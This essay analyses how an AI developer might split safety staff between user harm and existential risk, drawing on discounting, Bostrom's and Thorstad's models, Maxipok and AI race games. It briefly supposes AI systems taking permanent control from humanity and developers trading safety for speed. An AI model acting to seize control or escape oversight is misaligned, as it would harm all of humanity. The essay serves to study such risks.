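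*Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* (Tarsney, 2017) argues that in climate policy, a single rate represents these concerns so poorly that economists should drop it and find better ways to represent each. That seems right for an AI developer too. When discounting lives, the developer can leave out the growth term, estimate the chance that the future arrives, and decide separately whether it has any pure time preference.

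### Whether later lives matter less

Most moral philosophers think that δ should be zero. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit made the classic case for this in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), which asks readers to imagine learning, just after turning 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. The death is just as bad even though it comes two thousand years after the meal. Parfit had earlier compared time with distance. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, the distance does not excuse the harm. If δ is 3% a year, one death today counts for more than 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

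Cowen and Parfit accept that people often have good reasons to give later effects less weight, but argue that lateness itself is never one of them. For example, forecasts about the next century are less reliable than forecasts about next year, so people should give a distant harm less weight because it is less likely to happen. That reason applies equally to an uncertain harm tomorrow, but not to a harm in 2126 that is certain to happen.

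Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that discounting future wellbeing gives older people's lifetimes more weight than younger people's. At 3% a year, someone born 25 years after another person counts for about half as much. A developer with many teenage users would have to give their lives less weight than their parents', which few people would defend.

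The best case for a positive δ appeals to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without believing that their children matter more from everyone's point of view. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen argues that a generation may have similar reasons, which philosophers call agent-relative, to care more about its near descendants than its distant ones. In a talk, Mogensen answers the objection that discounting gives later people a lower moral status by arguing that someone can favour those closest to them and still accept that everyone has the same status.

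Parfit had two objections to this kind of argument. First, partiality may justify helping one's own children first, but it doesn't justify inflicting grave harm on strangers. Second, concern for strangers doesn't shrink to nothing as they become more distant, so the discount should level off. A constant yearly rate instead eventually reduces everyone's weight almost to zero. Mogensen defends the argument against both objections.

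The first objection is especially serious for an AI developer, because the risk comes from its own product. If its model helped someone create a pathogen that was still killing people in 2126, the developer could hardly excuse itself by saying it cared more about people in 2026. Extinction is a less clear case, because people who are never born suffer no injury, and preserving their chance to exist looks more like giving a benefit, where partiality is easier to justify. So partiality may justify giving nearer generations some extra weight, but it gives little support to the constant rate that economists use.

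### Adding extinction to the example

Suppose that the invented developer also has a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing human extinction, and that 100 million people would otherwise be born each year. (These figures are illustrative, and the real birth rate is higher.) At a 3% discount rate, the total weight of all future births is:

100 million × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ + …) = 100 million / 0.03 ≈ 3.3 billion

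Multiplying by the 1 in 100 million chance gives about 33 expected future lives lost a year. At any positive rate, the total is the yearly births divided by the rate, so a rate ten times lower makes the loss ten times larger. At a rate of zero, the sum has no limit, so the developer has to assume how long humanity would otherwise last. The table assumes a million years. The example's original 100 and 900 expected deaths don't change with the rate, because they all happen this year.

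| Discount rate | Weighted future births | Expected future lives lost a year | Compared with 100 user deaths | Proportional split of staff: users / catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 33 | a third | 9 / 91 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 100 | equal | 8 / 92 |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 1,000 | 10 times | 5 / 95 |
| 0%, for a million years | 100 trillion | 1 million | 10,000 times | 0 / 100 |

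The last column applies the proportional rule to all the expected losses, including 900 deaths from the smaller catastrophe and 80 from extinction killing the 8 billion people now alive. Before the developer considered extinction, this rule gave 10 staff to user harm. With extinction included, it still gives 9 at a 3% discount rate and 8 at 1%, so a manager who discounts at an ordinary rate can almost ignore future births. At a zero rate, future births determine the whole division, and user harm gets about 0.01 staff.

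The "lives lost" in the table are those of people who would never exist. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On that view, the third column is zero at every discount rate, and the developer counts only the 80 expected deaths among living people as the harm from extinction.

### Why Bostrom would accept a long delay

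The bottom row assumes that humanity stays on Earth at its present size. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy. He estimated that it has about 10^13 stars and supposed that each could support 10^10 people, for a population of 10^23. Each second's delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, he estimated that the loss would be about 10^38 potential lives per century of delay.

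Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Suppose that a settled universe would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total value, and cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that the one-point cut is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that a utilitarian's first priority should be to minimise existential risk.

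The calculation requires that value count the same, or very nearly the same, whenever it occurs. Bostrom says that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting, but the trade-off between safety and delay is far more sensitive to it. With a constant discount rate, each year of delay takes the same percentage off the value of everything that follows. If survival is otherwise almost certain, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk is worth a delay of about ten years at a rate of 0.1%, one year at 1%, and four months at 3%. Delaying a release is part of a developer's safety effort, so two managers who agreed about every risk but used different discount rates could disagree about whether to hold back a model for a few months or for as long as the safety work took.

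### When the danger continues

Surviving the present danger is so valuable in Bostrom's calculation because humanity then has a good chance of lasting for billions of years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* asks what happens if the danger continues. It starts from a Simple Model that it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, after which there is no further value. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

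v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The value of the work is therefore:

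fr × v/r = fv

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Halving the higher risk removes more risk, but it also saves less future, because another catastrophe will probably come later anyway. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far below Bostrom's numbers.

Halving a high risk may be harder than halving a low one, so Thorstad also considers work that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. An absolute cut of *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. In this model, the same cut is therefore worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%, although people who think humanity is in great danger usually see the danger as a reason to spend more on existential risk.

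The invented developer contributes an absolute risk of 1 in 100 million, and a century of births is 10 billion lives. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the expected loss of future lives is:

1/100,000,000 × 10 billion / 0.2 = 500 lives

That is five times the user harm, instead of the 10,000 times in the table's bottom row. The manager still has no pure time preference, but a constant 20% risk per century works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year.

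More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the value grows with the square of the time elapsed, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If every century has the same value, even permanently lowering the risk per century from 20% to 18% is worth only five-ninths of one century.

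The very large numbers return if the risk will soon fall for good. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose that the high risk *r* lasts for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level *s*. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century, where the work raises its chances by *fr*, and then the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous centuries. The work is worth:

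fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part, which covers the dangerous period, is at most *fv*. The second part can be very large if *s* is tiny and *N* is small. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
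|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For the invented developer, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% raise the expected loss from 500 future lives to about 800,000.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Another hope is that humanity will settle other planets. That would protect it from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A few colonies on Mars would also probably not be safe from a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But the model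 treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who expect a catastrophe worry about new technology.

These doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that the hypothesis is false, and expected value is very sensitive to whatever probability it still has. A manager who gave the two-century version a 1% chance and the Simple Model 99% would still expect to lose about 8,500 future lives a year, 85 times the user harm. To reject that result, the manager would need either a much lower probability or an objection to fanaticism. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by controlling other risks, which matters most to an AI developer.

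### Counting only people now alive

The larger figures all depend on valuing people who may never exist. *Astronomical Waste* also considers a utilitarian who doesn't value them and thinks extinction is bad only because it cuts existing lives short. If nobody alive today will survive to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. Bostrom says that preventing it would then be very important but not completely dominant, and would compete with work on poverty and disease.

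Shulman and Thornley argue that even this justifies much more spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. These imply a combined risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

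They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They judge that this would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

- At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
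- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which makes the benefit over five times the cost. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

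The discount rate matters much less here than in Bostrom's argument, because the benefits come within a decade. Lowering it from 7% to 3% raises the $646 billion by less than half. The 0.1-point cut is the weak point because it is a judgement. The spending would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only living Americans counted, and nobody can measure differences that small.

The result also doesn't determine how a developer should divide its staff, since both its teams might pass the same test. The plan costs about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save, or $80,000 for each life worldwide. A company that could prevent a user's death for $50,000 would save more lives per dollar by starting there. But by this argument, a manager can give catastrophic risk a large share without taking any view about future generations. In the invented example, 980 people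 now alive are expected to die from catastrophe, compared with 100 from user harm.

### When living people should want superintelligence

A manager might expect that counting only living people always favours caution over progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that it often favours speed. The working paper asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill them all but might also cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, gives more expected years than never launching if:

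(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. Discounting with a 3% pure time preference lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because the possible loss is mostly near and the possible gain is mostly centuries away.

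At a 3% discount rate, the 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to about 44%. This explains why, with a 50% risk and no prospect of safety progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once if future years aren't discounted, but never to launch if they are discounted at 3%. The effect is smaller, and can reverse, if superintelligence also makes life much better, since impatient people want those improvements sooner. If life afterwards is twice as good, the 11.3-year delay falls to 6.7 years.

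Bostrom's more detailed models support developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release. Researchers would probably learn fastest once they could test the actual system. On this view, delaying release is most valuable when a dangerous model already exists, and becomes less valuable as the easier safety problems are solved.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure is a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom says that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and when he gives additional years a diminishing value, the recommended delays mostly get longer. He also warns in the online version that the paper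 omits factors that would matter to an overall judgement.

The largest omission is future generations. Under the valuation in *Astronomical Waste*, it would be worth waiting fifty years to reduce the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point, but in the 2026 model, most people now living would die before the launch.

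## When one outcome settles the whole future

A winner-take-all risk has an all-or-nothing, permanent outcome that settles the whole future. Human extinction is the clearest example. Another would be an AI that took permanent control from humanity and did nothing worthwhile with it. A developer that thinks it faces such a risk, and gives future lives the same weight as present ones, will probably put all its safety staff on catastrophic risk. It can arrive at this allocation without adopting a lexical rule.

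### A corner without a lexical rule

If *p* is the probability of the good outcome, *V* is the value of the future that follows it, and the bad outcome counts as zero, then the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*. Suppose again that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 100 million births a year, for a total of 100 trillion lives. A few years' delay then reduces the expected value no more than a tiny fall in *p* does, as in Bostrom's argument about delay, so a manager can almost ignore dates and consider only how each decision changes *p*.

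Suppose the hundredth person on catastrophic risk lowers the yearly chance of extinction by only 1 in a trillion. That person saves an expected 100 future lives a year, as many as die from user harm. The first person to work on user harm might prevent five deaths, so the marginal rule keeps all 100 staff on catastrophic risk. All the figures for this invented developer are illustrative.

A strict lexical rule that put catastrophe first would give the same division, but this manager would still make trade-offs. If the hundredth person lowered the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 20 trillion, the manager would move them to user harm. The division also depends on the good outcome being permanent. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, the expected future would contain only about 50 billion lives. The hundredth person would then save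 0.05 of a life, and some of the staff should work on user harm.

### Maxipok

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sums up this reasoning as Maxipok, the principle of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom's examples include a civilisation that never recovers from collapse and a rich world run by machines that have no conscious experiences.

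Bostrom supports the principle with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the war that kills everyone ends a history that could continue for a billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth throughout that time, at least 10^16 lives are at stake. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

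Bostrom nevertheless calls Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. It applies when people act from impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he says there are clearly other moral ends. A company that owes something to its own customers is not acting only from impersonal concern. He also distinguishes Maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can remove all existential risk, the worst case always includes extinction, and maximin would imply that everyone should just enjoy the time left.

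Maxipok covers fewer risks than a developer's catastrophic-risk team normally would. Humanity would survive the invented epidemic, so under Maxipok its 900 expected deaths a year, like the 100 deaths from user harm, matter only if they make an existential catastrophe more likely. A manager who followed the principle strictly would move people from work on ordinary epidemics and user harm to work on extinction and permanent loss of control.

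### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against Maxipok without rejecting concern for the distant future. Their objection is that people can also improve the future in ways that do not prevent an existential catastrophe. They compare each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if the person takes the action. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by:

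(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the baseline future has a value of 1 and there is no other existential risk, the calculation is:

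- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Under maxipok, one should choose the world government because it lowers the risk, even though the expected value of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The government would be worth having only if the original risk were above 5%. A developer could face a smaller version of this choice. It might reduce the danger of misuse by reserving its most capable models for itself and a few governments, but this would concentrate power in very few hands.

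### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this almost never arose. An assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy would ensure that. Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action can move them out of these two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for it.

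One view is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible, so a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. They also consider the hope that very rich people will run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as living as long as possible, have no obvious limit, and people with moral aims could have the wrong ones, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

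Another argument is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. Few people would trade a future in which 100 billion people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world is far below it. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a limit, because ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Without such a limit, terrible futures would vary greatly in value, which contradicts Dichotomy. Since humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems, even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering could make survival bad in expectation, and a principle that favours survival would then be a mistake.

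The third argument is that the best use of resources may produce far more value than almost any other likely use. If the best use is a thousand times better, a future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument, but they think Dichotomy can fail even if the argument is right. If different groups settle different parts of space and those who choose the best use control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value. Raising that share would make the future more valuable without preventing a catastrophe.

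Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. A manager who thinks the future might be all-or-nothing, but might instead vary by degree, should expect a mixture of the two. MacAskill and Assadi reject the reply that the all-or-nothing theory should dominate the calculation because its best futures are so much better. They argue that nobody has a reliable way to compare value across moral theories, and that a person who reasons this way will soon be following whichever theory has the highest stakes, however unlikely it is.

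The three arguments seem too weak to establish that the future is all or nothing. The objection about dividing resources is especially strong, because it requires only that people with different values survive and keep control of some resources.

### A rule of thumb can survive counterexamples

In online discussion of the paper, some readers objected that a heuristic cannot be false. The test of a heuristic is how often it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules people might use. MacAskill and Assadi criticise the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. The world-government case is a counterexample to that claim, but it is weaker evidence against a rule of thumb, which Bostrom never expected to work every time. To replace the heuristic, its critics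 would have to show that people would usually do better by following some other rule.

One reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the permanent changes that would predictably move humanity away from the best futures would also leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another reader pointed out that if thousands of groups divided up space, their good and bad choices might average out. Anyone today would find it hard to influence that average, so surviving until the division would again be the main concern. Maxipok also has a practical argument in its favor, since rival governments are more likely to agree to avoid extinction than to agree on what the future should look like.

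As a heuristic, Maxipok gives an impartial manager at the developer a reason to look first at projects that reduce existential risk, because one of them may be worth far more than the alternatives. It doesn't justify assigning the hundredth employee to such work when that employee's best project might lower the risk by an undetectable amount. To justify assigning everyone to existential risk, the manager would need a stricter claim than the heuristic, or a reliable estimate of the last employee's effect.

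Anyone who follows Maxipok still has to know which actions reduce the risk. A comment on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes two opposite strategies for AI. People could try to slow its development, or keep building it and hope to make it safe before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. The second strategy makes sense only if it matters a great deal who finishes first.

### A race that only one developer wins

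*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

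A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which is ε/*n*. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

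s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity lower the safety level. A higher μ raises it, because cutting safety then gains a team less relative to differences in capability. The table applies the model's formulas to maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, where the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

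| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If enmity falls to 0.5, the 60% in the first row falls to 20%. Adding teams can make the race less dangerous when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

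Information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when reducing safety is worthwhile. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how far ahead it is. With a large lead it can be careful, but with a small one it has to give up safety to keep a rival from overtaking it. Teams that knew nothing about capabilities would choose the same moderate level of safety in both cases.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this effect of position. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in a simplified game may behave differently from companies.

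Later models suggest that some information can make a race safer. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology only up to a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that hidden capabilities also make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. So it may help developers to know that a rival has slowed down, even if knowing that the rival is only slightly behind is dangerous.

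### What position is worth to the developer

Both kinds of safety work can set the developer back in the race, because they use staff who could otherwise help it build better models sooner. The race model includes only work that prevents disaster, and extending it to work on user harm gives an uncomfortable result.

Suppose that the invented developer has a 40% chance of winning, that its AI would be safe with a probability of 90%, and that its rival's would be safe with a probability of 80%. The overall chance of a good outcome is:

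0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%

More work on catastrophic risk might raise the developer's own safety to 95% and lower its chance of winning by five points, to 35%. The chance of a good outcome would rise to 85.25%, so the work is worth the lower chance of winning. If the developer gives up the same five points to protect users, its own AI is no safer against disaster, and the chance of a good outcome falls by half a point, to 83.5%. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that is a loss of 500 billion expected lives. A manager who accepted these numbers would cut user protection first, except where it helped the company compete by keeping customers or avoiding lawsuits.

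The calculation depends on the developer being safer than its rival. If both were 90% safe, an impartial manager would not care which of them won, and neither would have an altruistic reason to hurry. Every developer has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. If they all believe it and all cut safety to stay ahead, most of them are wrong, and the race is more dangerous than if none of them had reasoned this way.

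Whether an AI race settles the whole future depends partly on whether the winner keeps its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the winner's ability to turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue, and suggests that fear of losing could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the winner-take-all assumption may be mistaken if several developers succeed at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery prevent anyone from monopolising the technology. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is small, neither side gains much by taking risks to win, and self-interest may favour a moratorium.

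A smaller advantage doesn't necessarily end the race, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead over two tied rivals gives a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied. The developers still race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario as inputs, so neither is a forecast. The comparison shows how large the effect of competition could be in a very dangerous situation.

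Gan's model also gives reason to doubt how much extra safety staff would achieve in a race. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because developers would respond by racing harder. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the same restraint by all of them. A manager who ignores rivals' responses could overestimate the benefit of safety work. In a race, the most valuable person to assign to catastrophic risk might be someone who works on rules that bind every developer, or on ways to verify that other developers are following them.

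### If futures vary by degree

Rejecting Dichotomy would not by itself direct much effort to user harm. MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the distant future to broaden their focus to "grand challenges", where today's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the treatment of digital minds, the control of resources in space, and the institutions in place when AI overtakes humans. On the million-year figures, 0.1% of the future is 100 billion lives, so such a project would far outweigh 100 user deaths, just as preventing extinction does. An impartial manager might move some people from extinction work to these projects and still assign nobody to user harm.

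Work on user harm could compete with work on catastrophic risk if it also had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think the goals built into the first human-level AI systems could affect the future indefinitely. A company that trains chatbots to keep distressed people talking may carry the same priorities into its later systems. A law that makes developers pay for injuries to users could become the model for rules about greater dangers. And if a company conceals injuries to its users, the public and regulators have less reason to believe its reports about catastrophic risk.

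MacAskill and Assadi argue that civilisation may soon enter a state that it is very unlikely to leave, in reply to the general objection that effects like these fade long before they matter to the distant future. For example, an advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. They think that this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. An early change then has to last only until the lock-in. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to stay in power permanently. Similarly, a liability law passed in 2027 could have permanent effects if it still shaped how companies behaved when they built such a system.

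If one person's work on user harm made the surviving future better by even one part in a trillion, it would be worth 100 of the 100 trillion lives, as much as the hundredth person working on catastrophic risk contributes. But nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even be confident that it is positive. For example, software that watches for users in crisis could also accustom people to companies reading their private conversations, and strict liability could drive out small developers and leave power with a few large ones.

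## Dividing by what the next unit of effort achieves

Under the marginal rule, a developer moves staff from one risk to the other until the last person on each prevents the same expected harm. The result can be all staff on one risk, a proportional split, or almost anything in between, depending on how quickly each team runs out of useful work.

Suppose that *x* staff work on catastrophic risk and *y* on user harm, with *x* + *y* = 100. Let F(x) and G(y) be the expected deaths that the two teams prevent in a year. F′(x) is then roughly what the last person on catastrophic risk prevents, and G′(y) what the last person on user harm prevents. Moving someone from user harm to catastrophic risk gains F′(x) and loses G′(y). If the gain is larger, the developer should make the move, and if it is smaller, it should move someone the other way. No move helps when:

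F′(x) = G′(y)

Sometimes the two sides never become equal. If the hundredth person on catastrophic risk would still prevent more harm than the first person on user harm, all 100 should work on catastrophic risk. The rule can also fail when a team achieves little until it reaches a certain size. If a monitoring system needs ten people before it catches anything, a manager who moved people one at a time would never build it, because each of the first nine would prevent nothing. The manager has to compare the harm all ten would prevent together with the harm they would prevent elsewhere.

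### How the shape of returns decides the split

Suppose that a team of *x* people prevents harm equal to w × x^a, where *w* is a weight and *a* is between 0 and 1. The lower *a* is, the faster returns diminish. The last person prevents a × w × x^(a − 1), so the two teams are in balance when:

w₁ × x^(a − 1) = w₂ × y^(a − 1)

x/y = (w₁/w₂)^(1/(1 − a))

Each team's share of the staff is therefore proportional to w^(1/(1 − a)). In the running example, whose figures are all illustrative, catastrophic risk has a weight of 9 and user harm a weight of 1, because they cause 900 and 100 expected deaths respectively. With square-root returns, *a* is ½ and the exponent is 2, so the catastrophic-risk team gets 81 staff for every one on the user-harm team.

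With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a team prevents the same additional harm. The last person on a team of x people prevents harm proportional to w/x, where w is the weight of that team's problem, so the staff split is 9 to 1, as under the proportional rule. If returns diminish faster, so that the remaining harm is w/x and doubling a team halves it, the last person prevents about w/x², and the split follows the square roots of the weights, 3 to 1.

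The weights of 9 and 1 assume that teams of equal size would prevent the same fraction of each harm. In the last column of the table, work on catastrophic risk is instead assumed to be a tenth as effective, which lowers its weight from 9 to 0.9.

| Returns | Gain from doubling a team again, relative to the first doubling | Staff on user harm / catastrophic risk | The same, if catastrophe work is a tenth as effective |
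|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 times | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Square root | 1.4 times | 1.2 / 98.8 | 55 / 45 |
| Logarithmic | equal | 10 / 90 | 53 / 47 |
| Remaining harm is w/x | half | 25 / 75 | 51 / 49 |

The proportional rule is right for logarithmic returns and wrong for the others. With linear returns, it wastes ten people on user harm. If x people reduce a harm of size w to w/x, it assigns too few people to user harm. The proportional 10/90 split then leaves 10 expected deaths from each harm, or 20 in total, while a 25/75 split leaves 4 from user harm and 12 from catastrophe, or 16 in total.

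A moderate mistake about the shape of the returns may make little difference. With square-root returns, the proportional split prevents only about 2% less harm than the best one. Mistakes about the weights can be worse. With the same returns, if catastrophe work is a tenth as effective as assumed, a developer that keeps 90 people on it prevents 13% less harm than it could.

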